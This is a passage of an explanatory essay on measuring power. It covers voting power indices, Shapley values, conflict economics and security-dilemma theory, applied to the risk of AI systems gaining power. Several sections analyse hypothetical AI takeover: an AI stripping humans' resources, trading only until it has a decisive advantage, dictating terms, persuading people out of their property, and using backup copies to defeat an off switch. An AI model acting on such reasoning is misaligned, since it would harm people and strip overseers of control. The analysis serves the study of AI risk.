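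Suppose instead that the farmers have one vote each and replace unanimity with majority rule. Under unanimity, Ana is decisive only if both of the others vote yes, which is one case in four. Under majority rule, she is decisive whenever the other two disagree, which is two cases in four.

| Each farmer's power | Unanimity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 1/3 | 1/3 |
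| Absolute Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Power to prevent action | 1 | 1/2 |
| Power to initiate action | 1/7 | 1/2 |

The absolute index doubles for everyone, while the other two don't change. The last two rows show measures that the sociologist James Coleman introduced in 1971. *Power to prevent* is the chance that a voter could have stopped a proposal, given that it passed, and *power to initiate* is the chance that a voter could have passed it, given that it failed. Under unanimity a proposal passes only if all three vote yes, so each of them could have stopped it. It fails in the other seven combinations, and Ana could have passed it in only one of them, where she alone voted no.

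So the new rule leaves every farmer worse off in one respect, because each gives up a veto. The absolute Banzhaf index is the harmonic mean of Coleman's two measures, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number, so it can rise even when one of them falls. A farmer who mainly fears losing water might prefer unanimity. People who want to be able to stop an AI system would also care mostly about power to prevent.

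A voter's share of power can fall while its absolute power rises. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of a committee of four with a quota of three votes, in which three members have one vote each and the fourth has none. Giving the fourth member one vote raises the absolute index of each other member from 1/4 to 3/8, because a proposal no longer needs all three of their votes. But their normalised indices fall from 1/3 to 1/4, because the total, though larger, is now divided equally among four voters instead of three.

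In another of their examples, seven voters have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and the quota is 11. When the largest voter annexes the vote of one of the smallest, its absolute index rises from 33/64 to 34/64, but its normalised index falls slightly, from 47.8% to 47.2%. The annexation also doubles the absolute index of each of the four remaining small voters, from 1/64 to 2/64, because the largest voter can now win without the second voter if it has the support of four small voters instead of five. Judged by the normalised index alone, the largest voter would seem to have lost power by taking a vote. This paradox doesn't occur with the Shapley–Shubik index.

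Shares of power can also mislead about whole institutions. Shapley and Shubik noted that if a bill needs the approval of every chamber of a legislature, making bills easier to block in one chamber generally raises that chamber's share of power. The change also makes the legislature as a whole less able to act.

### When a newcomer makes everyone better off

The Shapley–Shubik index is a special case of the *Shapley value*, which divides the gains from working together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it as the amount a player adds, on average, to those who arrived earlier in a random order:

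value of player i = E[ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

P is the set of players who arrived before i, and v gives the amount that each coalition can obtain by itself. If every winning coalition obtains 1 and every losing coalition 0, the formula gives the Shapley–Shubik index. The values always add up to what all the players can obtain together. This total is fixed at 1 in a vote, but it can grow in other cases, such as a harvest.

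One of Shapley's examples has a landlord who owns a cornfield but doesn't work, and labourers who own no land. Let Ana be the landlord. With Ben as the only labourer the harvest is worth 1, and each of them gets half. Then Carl arrives:

| Who works | Harvest | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| Ben and Carl, who work well together | 4 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Ben and Carl, who get in each other's way | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

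In the second row, Ana is equally likely to arrive first, second or third, adding 0, 1 or 4 to the harvest respectively. Her share is the average, 1.67, and the labourers split the rest equally. Everyone gains when Carl joins. In the last row the harvest still grows, but Ben's share falls from 0.50 to 0.33 because Carl can replace him. With these payoffs, Ben gains only if Carl more than doubles the harvest, while Ana gains in both cases.

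Shapley's other well-known example is a market in gloves, where a left and a right glove sell for a dollar as a pair and an unpaired glove is worthless. One owner of a left glove and one owner of a right glove get 50 cents each. If a second left-glove owner joins, the right-glove owner's value rises to about 67 cents, and the first left-glove owner's falls to about 17 cents, the same as the newcomer's. A newcomer therefore helps those whose contribution it complements and hurts those it can replace, even when it takes nothing from anyone.

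These values describe shares in a bargain, so how they account for seizure depends largely on the choice of v. A coalition's v is what it can guarantee itself whatever outsiders do. If Ana could burn Ben's crop, his v might be zero even if the fire would ruin her as well. Shapley therefore limits the simple version to situations where carrying out a threat does very little harm to the person making it, and points to a modified version by John Harsanyi for threats that would do more.

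### Voters who don't toss coins

The absolute Banzhaf index gives every voting combination the same weight, as if each voter tossed a fair coin. Real voters share interests, join parties and copy one another. Ana's index under majority rule is 1/2, but if Ben and Carl vote together 90% of the time, she is decisive in only 10% of votes.

Banzhaf replied that the index measures the power the rules give people, averaged over many possible votes. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state has little chance of changing the result there, but that comes from how other citizens choose to vote. He also compared close votes to a rope's breaking point, which people use to measure the rope's strength even though ropes seldom reach it.

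This defence works for comparing constitutions, but the index can still be a poor guide if votes follow a different pattern. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model against American and European elections. The model implies that a voter's chance of being decisive within a state is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, but in the data it was roughly inversely proportional to the number itself. If one state has four times as many voters as another and four times as many votes in the national count, the model implies that each of its citizens is half as likely to decide the state's result and so has twice the power of a citizen in the smaller state. In the data, each is only a quarter as likely to decide it, so citizens of the two states have about the same power. Banzhaf had used the model to argue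 that a New Yorker's vote was 3.312 times as powerful as a vote cast elsewhere in the United States.

The assumption matters even more when one large voter faces a crowd of small ones. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund, shows that under majority rule, as the number of small voters grows, the Shapley–Shubik index of a large voter with a share w of all votes approaches w/(1 − w), while its Banzhaf index approaches 1. A voter with 20% of the votes therefore has a Shapley–Shubik index near 0.25 and a Banzhaf index near 1. The Banzhaf index treats the small voters as if they tossed coins, so thousands of them split almost evenly, with about 40% of all votes on each side, and the large voter's 20% decides nearly every question. But if 65% of the small voters agree, they have 52% of all votes and the large voter can't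 stop them.

AI systems could break the assumption in the opposite direction. In a committee with five equal votes, two cast by people and three by copies of the same AI model, every member has an absolute Banzhaf index of 3/8. If the copies always vote alike, they win every vote and the two people have no influence. Analysts can correct for this by treating the copies as one voter with three votes, and game theorists have built known alliances into the indices. Guillermo Owen did this for the Shapley–Shubik index in 1977, as *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) recounts.

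### Getting your way without power

The indices also ignore what voters want. In *The Banzhaf Power Index for Political Games*, Shenoy (1982) offered a version that takes voters' ideologies into account. But there is a good reason to keep preferences out of the basic measure, which is that people often get what they want by luck. Under the coin-toss model:

chance of getting your way = 1/2 + 1/2 × absolute Banzhaf index

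When Ana is a dictator, Ben's index is 0, but he still gets his way half the time, and more often if he usually agrees with her. The political theorist Brian Barry used "luck" for the chance of getting your way without trying, and "decisiveness" for how much trying adds to that chance. Turner and colleagues' POWER counts both, which is why Ben could have the maximum while he stood and watched Ana repair the pump.

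Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, extend decisiveness beyond yes-or-no votes using an agent's *menu*, the set of outcomes the agent could bring about by reporting different preferences while everyone else's reports stay the same. A decisive voter's menu contains both yes and no, while any other voter's contains only one. When one agent is a dictator, everyone else always has a menu with only one outcome. An agent's *freedom* is its menu over outcomes that matter to it, and its power over others is its menu over outcomes that matter to them.

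They prove that luck can't replace freedom under every possible set of preferences. The result covers rules under which nobody gains by lying about their preferences, and it assumes that each outcome could be somebody's favourite. One such rule gives a person results at least as good as another rule does, whatever everyone wants, if and only if it always offers that person every option the other rule offers. A subject who happens to agree with a dictator may be content, but with some other preferences they would do better under a rule that offered more choice.

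Basteck and Lojkine also point out that a dictatorship can't be improved on if an improvement must leave everyone, including the dictator, at least as free. Giving Ben any say over the water board would sometimes take an option away from Ana. To object to her dictatorship on grounds of freedom, we have to use a relative measure that compares her menu with Ben's.

### Influence over a decision or a share of the spoils

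Felsenthal and Machover argue that much of the field confused two ideas of power. One is influence over whether a proposal passes, which Penrose and Banzhaf measured. The other is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide, and Felsenthal and Machover interpret the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of this. Coleman had already objected that most public decisions don't produce such a prize. If the water board votes to clean the stream, everyone downstream gets cleaner water, including those who voted against it. Treating influence as a share of a fixed prize implies that one voter can gain influence only if another loses it, which need not be true.

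One reply is that the Shapley–Shubik index can also measure influence, in a different kind of decision. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, considers voters who each have a favourite point on a scale, such as the amount of water to keep in a reservoir, and like other points less the further they are from it. Under majority rule, the winning point is the favourite of the *median* voter, who has less than half the votes on either side. If the voters' favourites are drawn independently from the same distribution, a voter's Shapley–Shubik index is their chance of being the median. Only one voter can be the median, so the index's fixed total reflects a real conflict over the decision. The conflict still depends on an assumption about preferences, since two voters who wanted the same water level could both get it.

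### Dividing credit among AI systems

Several AI researchers use these tools to measure each system's contribution to a joint result. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide a team's reward among language-model agents, and gives negative credit to agents that make the team do worse. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses Shapley values to share rewards among self-interested agents so that each has a reason to cooperate. Exact calculation becomes slow as groups grow, because the number of coalitions doubles with every new member. *InfluenceNet* (Kempinski and Kachman, 2025) trains neural networks to estimate both indices for voting games.

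Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, come closest to measuring the voting power of AI systems. They study groups of classifiers, which are programs that sort items such as images into categories. The group gives the answer with the most votes, and a random draw breaks ties. A coalition scores 1 if its answer is right, 1/2 if it ties between the right answer and a wrong one, and 0 if it is wrong. They found a way to calculate exact Banzhaf and Shapley values quickly, and used the results to choose which classifiers to keep.

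These scores measure how much a classifier helps the group reach the right answer, which can differ greatly from its influence. When there are two possible answers and two of three classifiers are right, the formula gives each correct classifier a Banzhaf value of 1/2 and the incorrect one −1/4. A classifier that is right along with one other on a third of the images, and is the only one wrong on the rest, therefore averages zero, even though its vote has exactly as much power over the group's answer as either of the others.

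## Growing or taking: models of resources and conflict

Ana won control of the water board by collecting rain, but she could also have gained fields by taking Ben's water. A voting index measures how either method changes everyone's influence, but it gives her no reason to prefer one. To predict her choice, a model has to include what she would give up and gain with each method.

### Stripping a region the agent doesn't care about

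Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, set out to prove a version of Omohundro's claim that AI systems will tend to amass resources. Their universe consists of separate regions, and a single agent acts in all of them. At each step:

1. The agent divides its resources among the regions.
2. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there.
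3. The region's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action.
4. The action may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones, which the agent can then spend in any region.

A resource can be energy, matter, a technology, or the equipment for reaching a distant region. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total value. It is *indifferent* to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

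In their smallest example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. Suppose an AI system values only its own region, 0000, and Ben lives in 1011. Using only its own bits, the system has to burn two to flip the other two, so it ends with two 1s. If it burns Ben's four bits instead, it can flip all four of its own.

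The general theorem relies on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions in one region that returns everything the agent puts in and at some point produces new resources. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and the resources from a cheap lunch there would let it achieve more elsewhere. Then every optimal plan includes actions that extract new resources from the region. The result also holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than any difference the region's state could make to the agent.

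Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this "seizing" resources, but they define the word as taking actions that increase the agent's own pool. Burning Ben's fields would count, and so would buying his spare corn at a profit. The theorem therefore proves that the agent's pool grows. It implies harm to Ben only if the best way to get resources from his region harms him. In the Bit Universe it always does, because burning bits is the only source of energy.

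An agent that values Ben's region doesn't leave it alone either. If the agent wants 1s there as well, it will burn each of his bits or set it to 1, with perhaps one exception, though Ben may have preferred a pattern such as 1011.

### What the model assumes about people

Benson-Tilsen and Soares suppose that humans live in one region and have preferences about its state. The humans take no actions of their own, and any response they might have to the agent is part of the fixed rule by which their region changes. The model can include other agents only to the extent that the main agent can predict how they will respond to its actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares want a better account of rivals with similar power. They also assume that the agent always finds the best plan and that nothing in their universe happens by chance. Tarsney objects that results tied to such a specific environment give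 only limited support to a claim about agents in general.

The model could represent resistance as a loss of resources, but the theorem may then no longer apply. The formal definition requires a cheap lunch to return the agent's resources at every step. If Ben destroys one of the system's drones, the raid isn't a cheap lunch, even if the system gains a hundred times what the drone was worth. Raiding him may still be the best plan, but establishing that requires comparing the gain with the loss.

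Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this comparison informally. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre contains about 100 million joules of chemical energy. They find it implausible that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. These figures measure how much energy is available to take, but don't account for how well people could defend it.

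The theorems don't mention trade, though it could be one of the agent's possible actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that an agent will trade with people only while trade brings in more than force would. They accept that trade may be the easiest way to get resources from people while the agent isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They expect trade to stop if the agent gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow world domination.

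Even profitable trade may only postpone a seizure. Suppose a system can earn 3 units of energy a year by trading with Ben, or strip his farm once for 20 units and end the trade. Over ten years, trade brings in 30 units, which beats stripping the farm at the start. But the system could also trade for nine years and strip the farm in the tenth, for a total of 47. Ben is safe only if he can still defend himself at the end, or if there is no last year and the discount factor is above 0.85, which makes continued trade always worth more than stripping the farm. Benson-Tilsen and Soares' agent values only the final state, so its plans always have a last step.

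### When both sides can work or fight

Economists who study conflict also model the victim's actions. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer compares the choice between growing resources and taking them to a race, which you can win by running faster or by tripping your opponent. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) examines who gains when rich and poor rivals both have this choice.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out a simple version of the model. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into one pool, and their fighting efforts, F₁ and F₂, determine how they share it:

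side 1's share = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

The share can also be read as the probability of winning the whole pool. The number m is the *decisiveness* of fighting. A side that fights twice as hard as its rival gets two thirds of the pool if m is 1, and four fifths if m is 2.

Suppose Ana has 140 units of labour and Ben has 60, each unit spent on farming produces one unit of food, and m is 1. If their harvests were secure, they would have 140 and 60 units of food. But suppose no harvest is secure, and Ana spends 50 units of labour on fighting. Ben's options include:

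| Ben's fighting | Ben's share | Food to divide | Food Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 140 | 23 |
| 30 | 38% | 120 | 45 |
| 50 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 60 | 55% | 90 | 49 |

Ben and Ana each do best by using 50 units of labour to fight when the other does the same, so this is the Nash equilibrium. Their best replies match because the amount of food depends only on how much they fight in total, not on who has more labour. Ana farms with her other 90 units and Ben with his other 10. Total food falls from 200 to 100, and each gets 50.

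Ben now has half the food instead of 30%, so his relative power has risen, but he has 10 units less than he would if both harvests were secure. Ana has 90 units less. Neither would gain by disarming alone, since a side that stops fighting gets nothing. Hirshleifer's *paradox of power* is that poorer sides often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to fight harder. Here Ben spends 83% of his labour on fighting and Ana spends 36% of hers.

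### Decisive force and large gaps in strength

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that each side puts m/(m + 1) times the average holding into fighting and ends up with the average holding divided by m + 1. This holds as long as the poorer side has more than m/(m + 2) times what the richer side has. Below that, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and still can't match its rival's effort. With holdings of 140 and 60, this happens once m exceeds 1.5.

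| Decisiveness (m) | Ana's fighting | Ben's fighting | Total food | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 33 | 133 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 66 | 60 | 74 | 41 | 33 |
| 4 | 75 | 60 | 65 | 46 | 19 |

In the first row, Ben ends up with more than the 60 units he could have grown in safety, so the weaker side has seized food from the stronger. Ana's share exceeds the 70% she would have had with secure harvests only when m reaches about 4. This fits Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only if fighting is decisive enough.

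A larger gap in strength also helps Ana, though less than one might expect. If she has 180 units and Ben has 20, with m back at 1, Ben puts all 20 into fighting and she puts in 43. She gets 94 units of food and he gets 43. His share is more than twice what he could have grown himself, and all of it comes from her harvest.

If both sides farm and fight equally well, the richer side, Ana, always ends up with less than she would have if all holdings were secure. If Ben grows some food, each side gets less than the average holding, which is less than Ana's own. If he grows nothing, the only food to divide is what Ana grows with the resources she doesn't put into fighting.

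*Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) adds a parameter for advantages in fighting, which Ana might get from technology or geography. If Ana holds 140 units and Ben holds 60, m is 1, and each unit of her effort counts for nine of his, she gets 91 units of food and he gets 25. She still ends up with less than 140, because Ben puts all his labour into fighting and grows no food for her to take.

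Taking yields much more against someone who doesn't fight back. If Ben expected no attack and put all 60 units into farming, Ana could put one unit into fighting and take the whole harvest of 199. The people in Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model are in Ben's position, since they can't change their plans when the agent tries to take their resources. The case for a powerful AI system seizing resources therefore depends heavily on whether people could see it coming and do anything about it.

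Being good at production can be a disadvantage when holdings aren't secure. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 units of labour each, but Ana grows four units of food for every one that Ben would grow. Each unit of labour she moves from farming to fighting loses four times as much food as it would for Ben, so she fights less. She puts 42 units into fighting and Ben puts in 83, and he gets 167 of the 250 units of food they grow. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas 1992) found this inverse relation between power and productive resources. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005), a later survey, gives the historical example of poor tribal federations that conquered richer settled states. The threat of seizure can also discourage growth. The survey reports a result by the economist Francisco Gonzalez that a country might turn down a better technology, even a free one, because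 adopting it would put the country at a disadvantage.

The equal division in the first example also depends on both sides being risk-neutral and producing the same good. If they are risk-averse, or if they produce complementary goods, the side with more resources generally gets a larger share.

### Peace that rests on weapons

None of this requires open fighting. Suppose a battle would destroy a fifth of the food. After spending 50 units each on weapons, Ana and Ben could fight and expect 40 units each, or divide the food peacefully and get 50 each, so both prefer to settle. But if they divide the food according to their chances of winning a fight, each still has to spend 50 on weapons first, because the weapons determine those chances.

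A different rule for dividing the food can reduce this waste. If each side takes what it could expect to get from a battle, and they split equally the fifth that the battle would have destroyed, weapons affect only part of the division. Each side then spends 44 units on weapons instead of 50 and gets about 56 units of food. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that bargaining rules and shared norms strongly affect how much rivals arm.

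Skaperdas's 1992 paper also shows that two sides can cooperate even when one dominates the other. An AI system might therefore use its greater strength to dictate the terms of peaceful trade with a human government, so the absence of violence would not show that people had kept their power.

An armed peace can also be unstable. Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) finds that rivals can keep up a balance of production and fighting only if fighting is not too decisive and each side has enough income to survive. Hausken's *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (2006) finds that the balance can survive much more decisive fighting if each side is a group whose members have trouble acting together. Copies of an AI system that shared one goal might not have that trouble, which would make them more like Hirshleifer's rivals, each of which acts as a single agent. A side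 may also attack because it fears a future shift in strength, even when settling would leave it better off today.

### What makes growth or seizure pay

Taking resources pays if the agent's expected haul is worth more than the effort, damage and lost trade it costs. Several features of a situation affect that comparison:

| | Favours growth | Favours seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | New resources are cheap to find or make | The stock is fixed and others own it |
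| Others' holdings | Law or good defences protect them | They are exposed |
| Force | Costly and destructive | Cheap and decisive |
| Trade | The agent needs other people's work | The agent needs only their property |
| What the agent values | How much it has | Whether it has more than others |

Easy expansion protects other people's property only if the agent has to choose between expanding and taking. A farmer with one free day can dig a new well or rob a neighbour, and will dig if the site is good enough. But an AI system that can copy itself may have enough workers to do both. It will then rob the neighbour as long as the robbery yields more resources than it uses, no matter how much it gains from digging.

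Gains from trade protect people best when the agent needs something it can't take by force. Forethought's speculative essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that abundant AI thinking would be most useful when combined with manual labour, factories and raw materials, which are spread around the world. This gives the AI's owner a strong reason to trade. But an agent could seize the factories and materials, and it would need less human labour once robots could do the work. Trade would then protect people only if fighting might wreck the factories.

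Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that enforcing property rights is expensive even in rich countries, but that legal protection, capable states and social norms can greatly reduce the costs of conflict. They also count lawsuits and lobbying as conflict, because each side spends resources to defeat the other's efforts. Success in these contests depends mostly on the ability to persuade. An AI system that could produce persuasive arguments very cheaply might therefore take things from people without any weapons, and a state that is good at preventing violence might not be good at stopping this.

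An agent that values relative power has a reason to harm others even when it gains nothing it can use. Suppose Ana can water fifteen fields and Ben ten. If she sabotages his pump, she loses two fields and he loses five, which leaves them with thirteen and five. She has no reason to do this if she wants a large harvest, but she does if she wants the largest possible share, because hers rises from 60% to 72%. Forethought describes a milder case, in which a country blocks sales of its own technology abroad, making itself poorer for a while but keeping others from catching up.

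### If there is plenty for everyone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. There is certainly a lot of energy beyond Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's output, according to Forethought.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that plentiful resources elsewhere don't stop an agent from taking the Earth's as well. It may be easier to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt, but an agent that can always use more resources will also strip the Earth unless doing so uses more resources than it yields.

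The reply holds only if the agent can always use more resources. Suppose the Bit Universe also contains a desert with four bits that nobody values. The AI system can burn those, flip all four of its own bits to 1, and then has nothing to gain from burning Ben's. If burning Ben's bits had even a tiny downside, the system would leave them alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares exclude this case by assuming that the agent values every region except one. If the system had an endless supply of 0s to flip, it would burn both the desert's bits and Ben's. An agent with a modest goal might also keep gathering resources if each extra unit made success slightly more certain.

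Abundance could still help people if the agent cared about them even slightly. If an agent has some concern for a region, the theorem applies only when the gain from stripping the region outweighs that concern. If the Earth would add a billionth to what the agent could achieve elsewhere, a preference for leaving people in peace would need to be worth only slightly more than that billionth to protect them. But the preference would have to be for what people themselves want, because an agent with its own plans for their region would reshape it. Abundance also helps less early on, because before an agent can build in space, most of the energy, metal and computing hardware within its reach already belongs to someone.

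An agent can leave everyone else far behind just by growing. Forethought considers economies whose growth rate rises with their size, so that output after time t is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, with no trade and no copying of technology. As the first economy's output approaches infinity, the second's approaches 120, three times its starting level. Real growth would hit physical limits long before infinity, but the second economy's share of total output could still fall close to zero while its own output kept rising.

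Forethought regards trade and copying as serious obstacles to this outcome. If the smaller economies traded with one another, a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them all, and it would probably have to work hard to stop them from copying its technology. The leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system first. As with Ana's meadow, the others would lose only what they might have claimed. They would also have little chance of defending what they had if the leader later decided to take it.

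## Security dilemmas: when one side's growth provokes the other's attack

People who expect a rival to outgrow them may decide to fight while they can still win. Growth that takes nothing from anyone can therefore provoke a rival to seize what the growing side has. Most of the theory comes from international relations, because no government can enforce the promises states make to one another.

### Refusing a gain because the other side gains more

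In the 1980s, scholars of international relations disagreed about what states want. Neoliberal institutionalists assumed that a state cares mainly about how much it gains, and they stressed the prospects for cooperation. Structural realists assumed that it cares mainly about how much it gains compared with others, and they stressed the prospects for conflict. In 1988 Joseph Grieco, a realist, put the second view into a formula:

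utility = V − k(W − V)

In the formula V − k(W − V), V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is how much the state minds its partner getting more. Suppose Ana and Ben can each water ten fields, and a shared ditch would let Ana water fourteen and Ben eleven. If k is ½, the ditch is worth 11 − ½ × (14 − 11) = 9.5 to Ben, so he would rather stay at ten.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced this behaviour to the constraints on states rather than their preferences. Each state in Powell's model wants only to get as much as it can for itself, but states can use force, and a state that has gained more is stronger in a fight. We can add force to the ditch example by letting either farmer fight for all 25 fields once the ditch is dug. If one farmer has more fields, that farmer wins 80% of the time. If they have the same number, each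 wins half the time.

| A fight destroys | Ana expects from attacking | Ana has at peace | Ben expects if they dig the ditch | Ben has without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the fields | 16 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| 40% of the fields | 12 | 14 | 11 | 10 |

Ben cares only about how many fields he can water. He still refuses the ditch in the first row, because Ana would use her lead to attack him, and he accepts the same ditch in the second. Grieco let k vary, for example with whether the partner was an old enemy, but the formula doesn't explain why Ben should care less about the gap when fighting destroys more. Powell's approach explains this and also suggests how to make the ditch acceptable to Ben. If Ana gives him enough water to leave them with 12.5 fields each, neither gains by fighting.

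*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, notes that the debate over absolute and relative gains used methods like those of economists, who assume that competitive firms and monopolies both want profit and explain their different behaviour by the market they are in. It also argues that gains from dividing a disputed good are relative whatever anyone prefers. For example, if India accepts China's hold on land that both claim, China keeps what India wanted.

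Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern for relative gains matters much less when there are many states. With ten farmers, refusing the ditch would protect Ben against Ana but leave him a field worse off against the other eight. This concern is therefore strongest in models with only two players, such as "humans" and "AI".

### Protection that looks like a threat

The political scientist John Herz named the *security dilemma* in 1950. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes it as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that this can lead states to war even if their goals are compatible. For example, Ana might hire guards to protect her dam. Ben can't be sure that the guards will stay at the dam, so he hires guards too, and both farmers end up poorer and more afraid.

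Jervis held that the danger depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether the means of defence look different from the means of attack:

| | Defences look different | Defences look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Defence has the advantage | Each side can make itself safe without alarming the other | Each side alarms the other, but modest forces can keep both safe |
| Attack has the advantage | Peaceful states can recognise one another, but aggressors are still dangerous | Each side has reason to arm heavily and strike early |

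People and AI systems may often be in the right-hand column. The backup copies in Carlsmith's example can defeat an off switch even if the system made them only to guard against a crash. An off switch protects people from a dangerous system, and it also lets them shut down a harmless one whose goals they dislike.

### Fear of an attack today

A *pre-emptive* attack comes from fear that the other side is about to strike. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

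The same problem can destroy every possible compromise. Let Ana and Ben dispute a stream worth 1. Ana's chance of winning is F if she attacks first and S if Ben does, and fighting costs them a and b. Ana prefers a peaceful share to attacking only if it is at least F − a. Ben leaves her alone only if her share is at most S + b. Some share satisfies both conditions only if:

F − S ≤ a + b

Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1, and whoever strikes first wins it 70% of the time. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting, each needs a share of at least 0.6 to prefer peace to striking first, and they can't both have that. If each loses 0.25, each needs only 0.45, so an equal split is stable.

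Attackers can also have an advantage in that war harms them less than it harms defenders. Fearon shows that this narrows the range of possible compromises but doesn't create the gunslingers' problem. New weapons might instead make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. Two states that care mostly about survival may then be less willing to fight, because war has become riskier for both.

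Fearon also argues that repeating the situation doesn't help the gunslingers cooperate. Repetition often supports cooperation because a player who cheats can be punished in a later round, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the one who shot him.

### Fear of a stronger rival tomorrow

A side launches a *preventive* attack because it fears what the other side will be able to do later. This can happen even when striking first brings no advantage and the other side shows no sign of planning an attack. Powell (2006) generalizes Fearon's argument about such wars in *War as a Commitment Problem*.

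Suppose the stream is worth 1 a year, and Ana and Ben discount the future by a factor of 0.9 a year, so having it forever is worth 10. A fight would permanently settle who owns it but destroy 20% of its value, leaving 8. Ben would win with probability 0.7 if he fought now. But Ana has bought rain tanks, and her larger harvests will soon pay for more helpers. From next year on, Ben's chance of winning will be p.

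1. If Ben fights now, he expects 0.7 × 8 = 5.6.
2. If he waits, the most Ana can give him this year is the whole stream, worth 1.
3. From next year on, fighting would be worth 8p to him. Ana might then give him only just enough to stop him fighting, which is worth 0.9 × 8p = 7.2p today.
4. Ben therefore attacks now if 5.6 > 1 + 7.2p, which means if p is below about 0.64.

Ana could promise to be more generous once she is strong, but Ben knows she would never accept less than the 8(1 − p) she could expect from fighting. So the most she can believably promise him from next year on is the rest, 10 − 8(1 − p) = 2 + 8p. Discounting that and adding this year's water gives 2.8 + 7.2p, which is less than 5.6 if p is below about 0.39.

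| Ben's chance of winning later | Fight now | Wait, if Ana later gives the minimum | Wait, if Ana later gives all she can believably promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.6 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 5.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 30% | 5.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

When p is between 0.39 and 0.64, peace depends on how much of the benefit of avoiding war Ben expects Ana to share. Below 0.39, no believable promise is enough to keep the peace. Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the total that peace would save (2 in this example).

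Ana has taken nothing and may have no wish to fight. Ben cares only about how much water he will get, not whether she is richer than he is. Her growth alone makes him attack, which leaves her expecting only 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 from the stream. She would gladly promise not to use her future strength against him, but once she had it she would gain by breaking the promise. This is a *commitment problem*. Better information wouldn't solve it, because Ben already knows Ana's strength and intentions perfectly.

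Powell argues that pre-emptive attacks follow the same logic over a shorter period. If Ben does not strike today, he gives Ana the chance to strike first, so waiting itself shifts power towards her.

In the model, the declining side attacks while the rising side waits. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that weak but rising states sometimes go to war, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. They add that large, rapid economic shifts between states are very rare. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the model doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example, fighting solves it because the winner gets the stream for ever. If Ana could recover from a defeat and buy new tanks, Ben would soon face the same choice again.

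### When the thing being divided is itself power

Sometimes a concession makes the other side stronger, which lets it demand another concession. Powell's examples include Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Fearon proved in a later paper that if each small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, the side making concessions never fights, even though it loses everything bit by bit. This is because the other side can always demand an amount that makes resisting no better than giving way.

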